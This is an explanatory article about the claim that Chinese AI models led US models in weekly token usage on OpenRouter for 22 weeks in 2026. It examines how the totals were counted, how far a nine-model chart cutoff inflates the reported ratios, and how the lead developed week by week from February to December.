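# Chinese AI models' 22-week lead over US models in weekly usage on OpenRouter

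## The 22-week claim and what it counts

On 28 September 2026, the Chinese state-run newspaper China Daily reported in *Chinese models lead in weekly global AI usage* (2026) that China's large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, had outpaced US models in weekly usage for 22 weeks in a row. Usage is commonly measured by the number of tokens, or small pieces of text, that a model processes. The article reported 62.22 trillion tokens for Chinese models and 14.2 trillion for US models in the latest week, 21 to 27 September, a lead of more than four to one. The run began in the week of 27 April. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reported that it had reached 30 weeks by 22 November.

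China Daily attributed the finding to OpenRouter, a US company through which software developers reach hundreds of AI models, and wrote that China's models were "firmly holding the top spot globally". OpenRouter publishes a figure for each model, but the newspaper 每日经济新闻 (2026), known in English as National Business Daily, calculated the totals by country and printed them that morning in *中国AI大模型调用量连续二十二周领跑*. Its totals include only the models listed on OpenRouter's weekly chart. "Globally" can only refer to OpenRouter's customers, wherever they live. On *LLM Rankings*, the page that carries the chart, OpenRouter warns that the data describe traffic routed through its platform and not the whole market.

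### Tokens and APIs

Before a language model processes a text, software splits the text into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed list. Common words are usually one token, and rarer words are two or more. The sentence "Pandas eat bamboo quietly." might become seven tokens: Pand, as, eat, bam, boo, quietly, and the full stop. A model whose list includes the word "bamboo" would need only six. The same document can therefore produce somewhat different totals on different models, which is one reason to be wary of small gaps in a token ranking, though not of a gap as large as four to one.

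A common rule of thumb is that four tokens make about three English words, so 62 trillion tokens a week is roughly 47 trillion words. OpenRouter counts both the text customers send to a model and the text the model returns, although China Daily's article described the US total as tokens "generated" by US models. If a program submits a long contract and asks whether it contains a termination clause, OpenRouter counts the whole contract along with the one-word answer. It counts the contract again if the program resubmits it with a second question.

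Developers also charge by the token, usually at a higher rate for output than for input. 宋 (2026), in *再度包揽全球前五！中国AI大模型周调用量环比增长50.96%*, listed the prices of Claude Opus 5.5, a US model released on 23 September, as $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. At those rates, a request with 10,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens would cost five cents, four of them for the input.

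The traffic in OpenRouter's ranking comes through an API (application programming interface), which lets a program send work to a model. For example, an online shop's software can send each customer email to a model with instructions for sorting it, then file the email according to the reply, without anyone at the shop seeing the exchange. The ranking doesn't include conversations in the ChatGPT or DeepSeek apps, because they don't pass through OpenRouter.

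### OpenRouter

OpenRouter, which started in early 2023, lets developers use models from different companies through one account and one request format. Without it, a developer who wanted models from five companies would ordinarily have to open five accounts, write five slightly different connections and pay five bills. To switch models on OpenRouter, a developer mostly has to change the model's name in the request. OpenRouter forwards the request to an inference provider, a company that runs the model on its own computers and sells the output. If that provider returns an error, OpenRouter tries the next one.

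Traffic can move quickly between models because switching takes little effort. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reported that V4.1 Flash, from China's DeepSeek, processed about one trillion tokens within 24 hours of its release on 10 September. The model led the chart the following week and again in the week of the China Daily report.

In August 2026 OpenRouter (2026) said that its community included over 10 million developers and companies, and that it handled more than 10 trillion tokens a day across more than 400 models. The figures come from the announcement of its sale to the US payments firm Stripe, and the community figure counts individuals and businesses together. Stripe agreed to pay over $7 billion, according to Fortune's *Stripe clinches over $7 billion deal to buy AI firm OpenRouter* (2026), a few months after investors had reportedly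 valued the company at $1.3 billion. Stripe announced on 10 November that it had completed the purchase, according to FinWave Japan's *Stripe、AIモデル選択基盤「OpenRouter」の買収を完了、収益とコスト最適化を支援* (2026), so the data behind the Chinese headlines come from a US business.

OpenRouter customers buy credit in advance, and OpenRouter adds a fee of 5.5% to each purchase, with a minimum of 80 cents. It then charges the inference provider's price for usage, without a markup. Large customers who already have a contract with a provider can connect that account instead. On the pay-as-you-go plan, they pay OpenRouter nothing on the first $25,000 of usage a month and 5% of the list price beyond that.

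OpenRouter's revenue therefore depends mainly on dollars spent, but its best-known chart ranks models by tokens and counts tokens from free and expensive models equally. The chart also ranks free versions of models separately. In early September, the top ten included free versions of one Chinese and one US model.

### What makes a model Chinese

The count assigns each model to the country where its developer is based, regardless of where its customers or the computers running it are. 陈 (2026), in *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus*, followed the same rule for a later week, crediting six of the nine most-used models to Chinese developers and the other three to OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia.

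That matters because many of the models on OpenRouter are open-weight, so companies other than their developers can run them. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, or parameters, for anyone to download. These are the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. Xiaomi released its MiMo-V2.6 models this way on 22 September. The larger version, Pro, has 1.02 trillion parameters, and the smaller one, Flash, has 309 billion. Few people have a computer that could hold either, but cloud companies do, and they can sell access to the models without sending anything to Xiaomi. According to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026), several providers often compete to serve the same model.

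With a closed-weight model, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, the developer keeps the weights to itself or shares them with licensed partners, and customers can only send requests and receive answers.

A start-up in Texas might send its work through OpenRouter to a data centre in Virginia that runs MiMo. The text would never leave the United States, and the payment might not either. National Business Daily's method would still add every token to the Chinese total, provided the model was on the chart. The method tracks who built the models that developers choose, which is worth knowing but easy to mistake for a measure of Chinese exports or of work done on Chinese computers. Open-weight models are not necessarily Chinese either, since Nvidia also publishes the weights of its models.

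### The developers and the week's leading models

A handful of companies make most of the Chinese models in the chart. Foreign readers are most likely to know DeepSeek. Chu (2026) recalled in *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* that the company shook the technology industry in 2025 by challenging US assumptions about what Chinese AI could do. Z.ai, known in China as Zhipu, makes the GLM models. Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, makes the Hy models, and Xiaomi, which also sells phones and electric cars, makes MiMo. MiniMax is a Shanghai start-up whose recent models include M3. Moonshot AI, in Beijing, makes the Kimi models. StepFun, also in Shanghai, joined the leaders a little later, when its Step 5 Preview reached OpenRouter on 8 October and ranked fourth for the week ending 11 October.

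On the US side, OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models, Anthropic makes Claude, and Google makes Gemini. Nvidia, best known for the chips that run much of the world's AI, also develops its own models, called Nemotron.

National Business Daily gave these figures for the leading models in the week of 21 to 27 September, along with one new entry further down:

| Rank | Model | Developer | Tokens (trillions) | Change from previous week |
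|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 19.6 | +24% |
| 2 | GLM 5.3 Flash | Z.ai | 16.3 | +16% |
| 3 | Space Bunny Alpha | Undisclosed | 13.9 | New |
| 4 | Hy4 preview | Tencent | 9.64 | −23% |
| 8 | MiMo-V2.6-Flash | Xiaomi | 5.51 | New to the chart |

Each of the top two models processed more tokens than all the listed US models combined. Space Bunny Alpha, a code-named model, had appeared on OpenRouter only that Wednesday. Its 13.9 trillion tokens counted toward neither country's total because nobody had confirmed who made it.

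Developers often use the word "Flash" for a smaller, faster and cheaper version of a model, as with the two sizes of MiMo. Three of the five models in the table have "Flash" in their names, so the chart is some way from comparing each country's best models. The US entries follow a similar pattern. OpenAI's strongest model that September was GPT-6 Astra, but the much cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna drew the heavy traffic on OpenRouter. In the week of 7 to 13 September, Luna ranked first of all models, with 18.2 trillion tokens. Chinese models still led US models that week, by 61.2 trillion tokens to 21.8 trillion, because they filled so many of the places below Luna.

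The China Daily article also left out National Business Daily's report that the Chinese total fell 7.77% from the previous week in the 22nd week, even though overall traffic on OpenRouter grew 13.18% to 146 trillion tokens. The US total barely changed. These figures don't undermine the 22-week claim, which requires only that the Chinese total exceed the US total each week, but a reader of the headline would probably have guessed that the Chinese total was rising.

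### A caution in the same article

China Daily printed a warning about the usage numbers from Zhong Xinlong, who directs AI research at the Future Industry Research Center of the China Center for Information Industry Development, an institute under China's industry ministry. Zhong said usage is not necessarily the same as technological leadership or commercial success. In his view, Chinese companies still had to turn their cost advantage into reliable services, stronger developer ecosystems and more valuable work for businesses. He also credited Chinese developers with moving quickly from testing a model to releasing it and shifting users onto it, and he thought this speed, together with low running costs, mattered more as AI took on longer tasks.

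Other Chinese coverage from the same month supports him on technological leadership. Yicai Global, reporting the 20th week of the run, wrote that no Chinese developer made the top five for capability and that only Z.ai and Moonshot made the top ten. By volume, seven of the ten leading models were Chinese, up from two a year earlier. Xiaomi presented MiMo-V2.6-Pro as the strongest open-weight model then available, with a score of 46 on an index of general ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, but acknowledged that it still trailed GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Developers were evidently sending large amounts of work to models they had no reason to think were the best.

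The weekly totals can't explain why customers used Chinese models more. Price is the obvious possible reason, but the totals don't separate low-priced use from free use, or a person's question from a program that sends the same file a hundred times. They also don't show who the customers were or what they wanted done. It is unclear from the headline whether Chinese models would still be ahead if usage were counted in requests or dollars. OpenRouter's customers have also chosen a service built for switching between models. Whether companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Google, or run a downloaded model on their own machines, have made the same choices is a separate and potentially much bigger question.

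## How the weekly count is made

The 62.22 trillion tokens in the September headline were added up in two steps. OpenRouter adds up the tokens in billions of requests to get a weekly total for each model. 每日经济新闻 (National Business Daily) then adds up some of those totals by country. OpenRouter's rules affect what a model's total means, but the apparent size of the Chinese lead depends far more on which models the newspaper includes.

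### Following one request

Suppose a programmer uses a coding tool to find a bug, and the tool sends the job through OpenRouter to Z.ai's GLM 5.3 Flash. The first message contains 6,000 tokens of instructions and code. OpenRouter forwards it to an inference provider, and the model returns a 400-token request for a second file. The provider reports both numbers, and OpenRouter logs 6,400 tokens under GLM 5.3 Flash for that day.

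The model retains nothing between requests, so the tool has to send the whole conversation again along with the second file. If the file is 300 tokens long, the new input is 6,700 tokens. The model answers with a 200-token fix, and OpenRouter logs another 6,900 tokens. The job has now added 13,300 tokens to the model's total, although the whole conversation is only 6,900 tokens long.

Most of the repetition is cheap, because a provider that has already processed the first 6,000 tokens can cache the result and charge much less to read it again. These cache reads still seem to count in full. OpenRouter's *Usage Accounting*, a page of its developer documentation, shows a sample record with 194 input tokens and 2 output tokens, for a total of 196, and lists cached tokens as part of the 194. The rankings add input to output, according to OpenRouter's *Data API*, so the example would count as 13,300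 tokens even if 6,000 of them were cache reads. This makes a large difference for agents, which OpenRouter describes as rereading their own work dozens or hundreds of times in a single task.

Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, often in text that the user never sees. OpenRouter records these reasoning tokens as part of the output. A model that writes 3,000 tokens of reasoning before answering "yes" therefore adds 3,000 more tokens to the ranking than a model that gives the same answer without reasoning.

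OpenRouter groups usage into days that run from midnight to midnight in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). The weekly ranking covers the last seven complete days, so on a Monday it covers the previous Monday to Sunday. That week ends at 8 a.m. on Monday in Beijing. The newspaper published its reports of 22 June and 27 July within three hours of that time, at 10:14 and 10:53 a.m.

A count made so early may not match a later one, since OpenRouter warns that it may restate its figures. For the last full week of November, OpenRouter's annual report gives a platform total of 250 trillion tokens, and *中国大模型调用量连续32周霸榜，DeepSeek拿下两项第一* (2026), a report on China National Radio's website, 央广网, gives 252 trillion. The gap is larger for the week of 9 November, for which the annual report gives 182 trillion tokens and the growth rate that Yicai Global published for the following week implies about 194 trillion.

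### Free, private and unlike tokens

OpenRouter ranks free versions of models separately, so one model can appear on the chart twice. The newspaper report *14.1倍领先！中国AI大模型周调用量领跑全球* (宋, 2026) lists Tencent's Hy3 third as a paid model, with 3.94 trillion tokens, and ninth as a free one, with 1.76 trillion, in the week of 20 to 26 July. Both entries counted toward the Chinese total. If the free version had ranked one place lower, its tokens would not have been counted.

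OpenRouter's rankings exclude private models, private connections to models, and requests from customers who require that nobody retain their text. Companies that handle confidential material are probably overrepresented in this excluded traffic, and the public data don't show which country's models they prefer. The rankings also exclude models whose usage isn't measured in tokens, such as those priced by the image or by the second of audio.

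OpenRouter does not correct for differences in how models split text. It publishes the token count that each provider reports and cautions that one provider's tokens are not directly comparable to another's. The newspaper still adds these counts together to get its country totals.

The error is probably small compared with the reported lead. If Chinese models split the same text into 20% more tokens than US models did, the 62.22 trillion tokens in the 22nd week would equal about 51.9 trillion US tokens. The ratio of Chinese to US usage would fall from 4.4 to 3.7.

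### Adding up the countries

OpenRouter's ranking for the week of 31 August to 6 September makes it possible to repeat the newspaper's calculation. These were the top ten:

| Rank | Model | Developer | Country | Tokens (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hy4 preview | Tencent | China | 14.7 |
| 2 | GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | US | 12.9 |
| 3 | GLM 5.3 Flash | Z.ai | China | 12.4 |
| 4 | DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | DeepSeek | China | 12.4 |
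| 5 | DeepSeek V4 Flash 0423 | DeepSeek | China | 5.19 |
| 6 | MiniMax M3 (free) | MiniMax | China | 5.02 |
| 7 | Hy3 | Tencent | China | 3.99 |
| 8 | Nemotron 3 Ultra (free) | Nvidia | US | 3.64 |
| 9 | GLM 5.3 | Z.ai | China | 3.02 |
| 10 | MiMo-V2.5 | Xiaomi | China | 2.35 |

The count must have stopped at the ninth model. The seven Chinese models in the top nine add up to 56.72 trillion tokens. Yicai Global reported a Chinese total of nearly 61.2 trillion for the following week, up 7.9%, which implies 56.7 trillion for this one. Including the tenth model would have brought the total to 59.07 trillion.

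The reason for counting nine models is less clear. OpenRouter says its chart groups models outside the top ten under "Others", but "Others" may take up the tenth place, leaving nine named models. CodeSOTA's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026), an independent analysis from April, found a similar arrangement in the chart that ranks developers, which names nine and combines the rest.

An earlier report confirms that the newspaper counts only charted models. For the week of 15 to 21 June, *18.81万亿Token！中国大模型周调用量连续八周领跑* (宋, 2026) gave figures for the four leading models, all Chinese, and a combined figure for two DeepSeek models, one of which was among the four. The five models add up to exactly 18.81 trillion tokens, the Chinese total in the headline. It also put DeepSeek's traffic across all its models at 8.65 trillion tokens, of which those two accounted for 7.47 trillion. The other 1.18 trillion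 tokens are missing from the Chinese total because they went to DeepSeek models too small for the chart, so the cutoff excludes some Chinese use as well as US use.

Assigning the charted models to countries is usually easy, since most come from well-known companies. Lower in the rankings, it takes some judgement. For example, CodeSOTA counted TNG Tech as a Chinese developer, although TNG is a German consultancy that has built variants of DeepSeek's models. Such cases have rarely come up among the nine leading models.

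Anonymous models are the exception. The newspaper assigns them to neither country, as its figures for the 22nd week confirm. The four Chinese models for which it published figures total 51.05 trillion tokens. Adding the 13.9 trillion for Space Bunny Alpha, an anonymous model, would give 64.95 trillion, more than the published Chinese total. If the US total of 14.2 trillion included Space Bunny Alpha, only about 0.3 trillion would be left for all other US models.

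The newspaper was already leaving code-named models out of its Chinese total in March. 宋 (2026) reported in *中国AI大模型调用量连续两周超越美国！神秘模型Hunter Alpha上榜* a Chinese total of 4.69 trillion tokens, when another code-named model ranked seventh with 0.666 trillion. The top three models, all Chinese, account for 4.13 trillion of that total, which leaves 0.56 trillion, too little to include the code-named model.

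Two counts of the same week can differ, even when the list of models is short. For the week of 16 to 22 March, Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Models Surpass US Peers by Global Usage* listed four US models in the top nine and put their total at 3.536 trillion tokens, a rise of 7.3%. *Chinese AI Models Overtake US in Call Volume for Three Weeks*, from BestHub, a site that collects technology articles, put the US total at 2.954 trillion, a fall of about 10%. Both reported the same Chinese total, 7.359 trillion. The difference of 0.58 trillion tokens between the US totals is about the size of a model near the bottom of that chart, so one count may have missed a model.

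### From the newspaper to the headlines

National Business Daily usually states that it calculated the figures from OpenRouter's data and that its country totals are for models that are 上榜 ("on the list"). Other outlets often leave out one or both of these qualifications when they repeat the numbers.

China Daily's report on the 22nd week credited OpenRouter with the comparison. It did not mention that a newspaper, rather than OpenRouter, had done the arithmetic, or that the comparison covered only nine models. *Chinesische Modelle führen bei der weltweiten wöchentlichen KI-Nutzung* (2026), a German version published the next day on the state-run portal China.org.cn, also omitted both facts.

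Two weeks later in the Global Times, Chu credited National Business Daily but left out the list. Chu wrote that AI models worldwide had processed 172 trillion tokens, including 86.74 trillion by Chinese models and 18.97 trillion by US models. Most of the remaining 66 trillion tokens probably went to Chinese and US models too far down the ranking to be included, though a reader could attribute them all to other countries' models, which would give those countries more than a third of the traffic.

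CCPIT, a Chinese trade promotion body, sourced the numbers more carefully in a report on a week in early April, attributing them to "media calculations based on OpenRouter data" and naming the newspaper. But it too presented the totals as covering Chinese and US models in general.

Yicai Global has been inconsistent in explaining the count. Its report on the 20th week attributed the country totals to data released by the platform and didn't mention the cutoff. Its report on the 30th week said that six of the top nine models were Chinese and the other three were American. It also listed kinds of usage that OpenRouter doesn't capture, including developers' own APIs and consumer apps. Of the English reports, this one makes it easiest to work out what the numbers cover.

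Chinese-language reports sometimes drop the qualifications too. 东方财富网's *中国大模型周调用量连续二十五周超过美国* (2026), a financial site's reprint of another outlet's story, follows the newspaper's wording closely and keeps 上榜 ("on the list"). It begins with "calculated from OpenRouter's latest data" but doesn't say who did the calculation. 华侨网's *连续15周霸榜！中国AI大模型调用量缘何跑赢美国？* (2026), on a Chinese-language news site in Canada, also omits the reference to the list. It says some people took the August figures to mean that Chinese AI had surpassed US AI, and calls that conclusion somewhat hasty.

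### Half of the tokens had no country

OpenRouter handled 146 trillion tokens in the 22nd week, of which the listed Chinese and US models processed 76.42 trillion. The other 69.58 trillion, or 48% of the traffic, were not assigned to any country. Space Bunny processed 13.9 trillion of these, and models ranked tenth or lower processed the rest.

An article on the Chinese technology site DoNews, *周Token消耗榜丨146万亿创新高，“太空兔”领衔4款新模型入榜* (未来科技界, 2026), breaks down the same week's top 20 models by country. Ten Chinese models had 71.87 trillion tokens, and eight US models had 26.61 trillion. The other two were a South Korean model and Space Bunny. The Chinese total was 2.7 times the US total across these 20 models, compared with 4.4 times when only nine were counted.

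The ratio of Chinese to US usage falls when the count expands from nine models to 20 because Chinese usage was more concentrated in a few very popular models. The larger count adds four Chinese models with a combined 9.65 trillion tokens, raising the Chinese total by 16%, and six US models with a combined 12.41 trillion, raising the US total by 87%. Nearly half of the US usage in the top 20 came from models below the nine-model cutoff.

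Counting one more model could noticeably change the ratio. OpenAI released GPT-6 Luna on 22 September, and by the end of that week it ranked tenth, with 2.86 trillion tokens. Counting the top ten would have included it and lowered the ratio to 3.6.

The cutoff also explains most of that week's fall of about 5.2 trillion tokens in the Chinese total. Two Chinese models, MiMo-V2.5 and Hy3, had dropped off the chart after ranking sixth and seventh the week before. But 未来科技界 ranked them 12th and 14th, and the surrounding figures put their combined volume at 5.1 to 5.5 trillion tokens. With those two included, the Chinese total would have been about the same as the previous week's.

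Counting by developer also gives a smaller ratio, because it includes all the tokens that a company's models process. CodeSOTA estimated that Chinese developers had 39.9 trillion tokens in the last four weeks of its data, up to mid-April. Its figures for Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia add up to about 28 trillion, a ratio of 1.4. The newspaper's totals for one of those weeks, as reported by CCPIT, were 12.96 trillion for Chinese models and 3.03 trillion for US models, a ratio of 4.3. The periods don't match exactly, but timing alone seems unlikely to explain such a large difference.

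### Whether US models could have been ahead

The nine listed models are too few to establish which country led in the 22nd week. Among them, Chinese models led by 48 trillion tokens, but nearly 70 trillion other tokens were not assigned to a country. If all of those had gone to US models, the US total would have been 83.8 trillion, above the Chinese total of 62.22 trillion.

That is an extreme assumption. If the unassigned tokens were divided only between Chinese and US models, US models would have needed about 85% of them to match the Chinese total, though the newspaper's figures don't rule that out.

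The top 20 comes much closer to proof. It covers about 114 trillion tokens and leaves 32 trillion outside. Giving all of those to US models, and then giving them Space Bunny too, produces the following results:

| Tokens counted | Chinese total (trillions) | US total (trillions) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nine listed models | 62.22 | 14.2 | 4.4 |
| The top 20 | 71.87 | 26.61 | 2.7 |
| The top 20, with all lower-ranked use assigned to US models | 71.87 | 58.6 | 1.2 |
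| The same, with Space Bunny also assigned to a US developer | 71.87 | 72.5 | 0.99 |

US models could have matched Chinese models only if both assumptions held, and neither is realistic. The lower-ranked models almost certainly included Chinese ones, since the DoNews column mentions a fourth DeepSeek model, V4 Pro, besides the three in its top 20. Tests reported that week also suggested that Space Bunny came from a Chinese developer.

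The same method gives an upper limit for the ratio. If Space Bunny and all the lower-ranked use had been Chinese, the Chinese total would have been about 117.8 trillion and the US total 26.61 trillion, a ratio of 4.4. This matches the newspaper's headline figure, which is therefore about as high as the true ratio for the whole platform could have been.

If usage of models below 20th place was split between countries in the same way as usage of those from tenth to 20th, Chinese models would have had about 85 trillion tokens and US models 43 trillion, or roughly two to one. Crediting Space Bunny to China would raise the ratio to 2.3. The split among lower-ranked models may have been quite different, but two to one is a more reasonable guess than four to one.

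Better data than the newspaper's nine-model total are available. Anyone with an OpenRouter account can download daily usage figures for the top 50 models, plus a single figure for all the others, going back to the start of 2025. Somebody would have to assign a few dozen developers to countries, which might take an afternoon. The nine-model total is quicker to produce, and readers can check it against a public chart.

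### The week with a ratio of 14.1

The largest lead in the newspaper's headlines that summer came from the week of 20 to 26 July, when 宋 reported that Chinese use was 14.1 times US use. The eight Chinese entries on the list processed 33 trillion tokens, and the only US entry, the free version of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, processed 2.34 trillion. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also had models on OpenRouter at the time, but none of them made the list.

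The reported US total had fallen by 68% in a week, from about 7.3 trillion tokens, as two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, dropped off the chart after ranking eighth and ninth. When a model leaves the chart, the count loses all its tokens, even if its use barely changed. The ninth-placed model that week had 1.76 trillion tokens, so each Claude model could have processed almost that many without being listed. Adding two models of that size would have raised the US total to about 5.9 trillion and cut the ratio of Chinese to US usage to 5.6.

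If Nemotron had dropped off the chart and another Chinese model had replaced it, the US total would have been zero and the ratio undefined. The newspaper's figures for the week before imply a ratio of about five. Two weeks after the 14.1 headline, the figures 华侨网 reported gave a ratio of 3.7.

Yet it is clearer who was ahead in that July week than in the 22nd week of the run. OpenRouter's total was 58 trillion tokens, and the listed Chinese models had 57% of it. Even if every other token had gone to US models, their total would have been only 25 trillion. On this evidence, the listed Chinese models' usage could have been anywhere from 1.3 to about 24 times that of US models.

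If the listed Chinese models have more than half of all tokens on OpenRouter in a given week, Chinese models must be ahead, whatever the unlisted models are and however many US models make the list. If they have less than half, the short list leaves the result open in principle, and confirming it takes a longer ranking.

Some weeks fall very close to the threshold. Chu's figures for 5 to 11 October give the listed Chinese models 50.4% of the platform's tokens, which is just enough. The figures that 东方财富网 reprinted for the following week give them 48.3%, which falls short. But in both weeks the listed Chinese models had about 4.6 times as many tokens as the listed US models.

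The weekly count is therefore much better evidence that Chinese models led on OpenRouter than of how large their lead was. The finding that they led holds up well under unfavourable assumptions, although the 22nd week is not quite certain. Claims that they were four or 14 times ahead depend on how many US models cleared the cutoff. Weekly changes in the ratio are even weaker evidence, because they may reflect a model moving from ninth place to tenth.

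More recent reports have changed the cutoff. For the week of 30 November to 6 December, 央广网 carried a count by the Chinese business outlet Yicai that used the top ten models. Seven Chinese models had 135.43 trillion tokens and three US models had 21.26 trillion, a ratio of 6.4. This ratio isn't strictly comparable with the earlier ones, because the tenth model was a Chinese one, from Z.ai, and a top-nine count would have been slightly lower. The seven Chinese models had 57.6% of the 235 trillion tokens on the platform, so Chinese models led regardless of how the remaining usage was divided.

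## The weekly record from February to December 2026

In late November 2025, MiniMax's M2 was the only Chinese model among the nine most used on OpenRouter. Yicai Global put the platform's total for the week ending 24 November at 7.18 trillion tokens. By August 2026, one DeepSeek model was processing more than that in a week.

Chinese models first passed US models in weekly usage in February 2026. They lost the lead at the end of that month and again in the second half of April, then held it from 27 April to at least 6 December. The listed Chinese models led in 40 of the 43 weeks from 9 February to 6 December.

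The table shows 13 of those weeks, with tokens in trillions. The platform total for March is calculated from the next week's growth rate, and the last row covers ten models instead of nine.

| Week (2026) | OpenRouter total | Listed Chinese | Listed US | Ratio | Top model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9–15 February | – | 4.12 | 2.94 | 1.4 | MiniMax M2.5 |
| 16–22 February | – | 5.16 | 2.7 | 1.9 | MiniMax M2.5 |
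| 16–22 March | 20.4 | 7.36 | 2.95 | 2.5 | MiMo-V2-Pro |
| 30 March–5 April | over 22.7 | 12.96 | 3.03 | 4.3 | Qwen3.6 Plus (free) |
| 13–19 April | 20.6 | 4.44 | 4.91 | 0.9 | A US model |
| 1–7 June | 36.1 | 14.19 | 3.2 | 4.4 | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
| 6–12 July | 54.6 | 27.58 | 6.33 | 4.4 | Hy3 (free) |
| 20–26 July | 58 | 33 | 2.34 | 14.1 | MiMo-V2.5 |
| 7–13 September | 127 | 61.17 | 21.76 | 2.8 | GPT-5.6 Luna |
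| 21–27 September | 146 | 62.22 | 14.2 | 4.4 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
| 5–11 October | 172 | 86.74 | 18.97 | 4.6 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
| 16–22 November | 210 | 111.16 | 19.21 | 5.8 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 |
| 30 November–6 December | 235 | 135.43 | 21.26 | 6.4 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 |

### The first lead, in February

The first Chinese lead, in the week of 9 to 15 February, depended heavily on one new model, MiniMax M2.5, which took first place that week and kept it for five weeks. Dataconomy, a technology news site, linked its rise partly to free offers. The coding tool Kilo Code gave users free access for a week from 12 February, and its rival Cline ran a similar promotion. M2.5 also performed nearly as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of software engineering, scoring 80.2% against 80.8%.

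The lead grew the following week, with 5.16 trillion tokens for Chinese models and 2.7 trillion for US models, according to National Business Daily figures quoted by CGTN, China's state-run international broadcaster. Usage of M2.5 fell by 37% in the week of 23 February to 1 March, shortly after Kilo Code's free week would have ended. Z.ai's GLM-5 dropped off the chart at the same time.

The newspaper reported in a 9 March headline that Chinese models had overtaken US models "again", with 4.19 trillion tokens, up 34.9%. That growth rate implies a Chinese total of about 3.1 trillion for the last week of February, 40% less than the week before. US models were presumably ahead that week. A later report by Coinlive, a financial news site, supports this because it described a US lead in mid-April as the first in nearly two months.

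The US lead is less certain once unlisted models are included. CGTN's ranking from around the end of February listed GLM-5 at more than 0.6 trillion tokens. If GLM-5 processed about that much in the week it left the chart, counting it would raise the Chinese total to about 3.7 trillion, roughly what the listed US models processed the following week.

### Six weeks in March and April

Chinese models narrowly regained the lead in the week of 2 March. The growth rates that 宋 published a week later imply 4.19 trillion tokens for Chinese models and 3.63 trillion for US models.

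The gap then widened quickly. Science and Technology Daily's *Token Surge Drives Chinese AI Models' Rise* (2026) reported that the Chinese total rose 56.9% in the week of 16 to 22 March, to 7.359 trillion tokens. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro took first place from M2.5.

News reports gave two US totals for that week, and the lower one, 2.954 trillion tokens, is probably a correction. Li (2026), in *China LLM usage tops US for fourth week*, reported that the US total rose 1.79% to 3.007 trillion tokens the following week, which is consistent only with the lower figure. Li also reported that the Chinese total rose to 9.857 trillion tokens, and in the headline attributed the surge in usage to OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents.

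China Services Info's *Chinese AI models lead global token consumption* reported that the week of 30 March to 5 April was the fifth in a row in which Chinese models led. They processed 12.96 trillion tokens that week, about three times their total in the first week of March, while the US total had fallen by about a sixth.

Nearly half of the Chinese tokens went to two new models from Alibaba. CCPIT's *Chinese AI models take top six spots in global usage rankings* (2026) reports 4.6 trillion tokens for Qwen3.6 Plus, which was free, and 1.64 trillion for its preview version. Alibaba launched Qwen3.6 Plus on the Thursday of that week, and by Saturday it was processing more than 1.4 trillion tokens a day, a record for a model on OpenRouter at the time.

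Chinese models still led in the week of 6 to 12 April, with 5.83 trillion tokens to the US models' 4.07 trillion, based on Coinlive's percentages for the following week. The Chinese models' spring run therefore lasted six weeks, but their weekly total had fallen by more than half from the week before.

### The interruption in April

US models took the lead in the week of 13 to 19 April, with 4.908 trillion tokens against 4.441 trillion. Coinlive listed four Chinese models on the chart:

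- DeepSeek V3.2, second, with 1.28 trillion tokens
- Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro, fourth, with 1.15 trillion
- MiniMax M2.5, sixth, with 1.05 trillion
- MiniMax M2.7, seventh, with 0.961 trillion

The model in first place must have been American. Otherwise, US models could have held at most the third, fifth, eighth and ninth places. Together, those models could have had at most about 4.35 trillion tokens, because no model can have more tokens than the one ranked above it.

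Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 was probably the leader or close behind. In early June, 每日经济新闻 reported that the model had dropped out of the top five for the first time in nearly two months, which would mean it had been in the top five since about mid-April.

The US lead was only 0.47 trillion tokens, and the nine listed models covered less than half of the platform's traffic. One or two Chinese models just below ninth place could have reversed the result. The short list also makes some of the Chinese leads doubtful.

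OpenRouter's total fell for a second week, to 20.6 trillion tokens, after ten weeks of growth. In a headline on 20 April, National Business Daily connected the fall with the rising price of computing power. Evans (2026), a technology analyst, described outages, tighter usage limits and price increases at Anthropic as software engineers began using far more tokens, and noted that OpenClaw had been cut off.

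Anthropic's problems might explain some of the overall decline, but they don't explain why Chinese models lost the lead. If they had been the main cause, US usage on OpenRouter should have fallen most, but the listed US total rose by 21% in the week of 13 April.

Alibaba's two Qwen models accounted for 6.24 trillion tokens at the start of April, but neither was on the chart two weeks later. The Chinese total fell by 8.5 trillion tokens over that period, so their disappearance could account for almost three quarters of the fall. Some of their usage may have continued below ninth place, where the count would have missed it.

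OpenRouter's traffic began to recover in the week of 20 to 26 April. US models were apparently still ahead that week, since the newspaper counts the new run of Chinese leads from the following Monday. The Chinese lead was therefore interrupted for two weeks. Without the interruption, the run in the September headline would have reached 30 weeks instead of 22.

### The run since 27 April

The newspaper did not publish a start date for the run, but counting back 22 weeks from 27 September gives 27 April. An 18 May headline announcing the third consecutive week implies the same date.

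DeepSeek V4 Flash 0423 and Tencent's Hy3 preview both arrived in late April. The DeepSeek model's number appears to come from its release date, 23 April, four days before the run began. Hy3 preview must have reached the top three at about the same time, because 宋 wrote in June that it had dropped out of the top three for the first time in nearly two months. Its usage rose 210% in the week of 11 to 17 May, and it took first place. DeepSeek V4 Flash took first place the following week and held it until early July.

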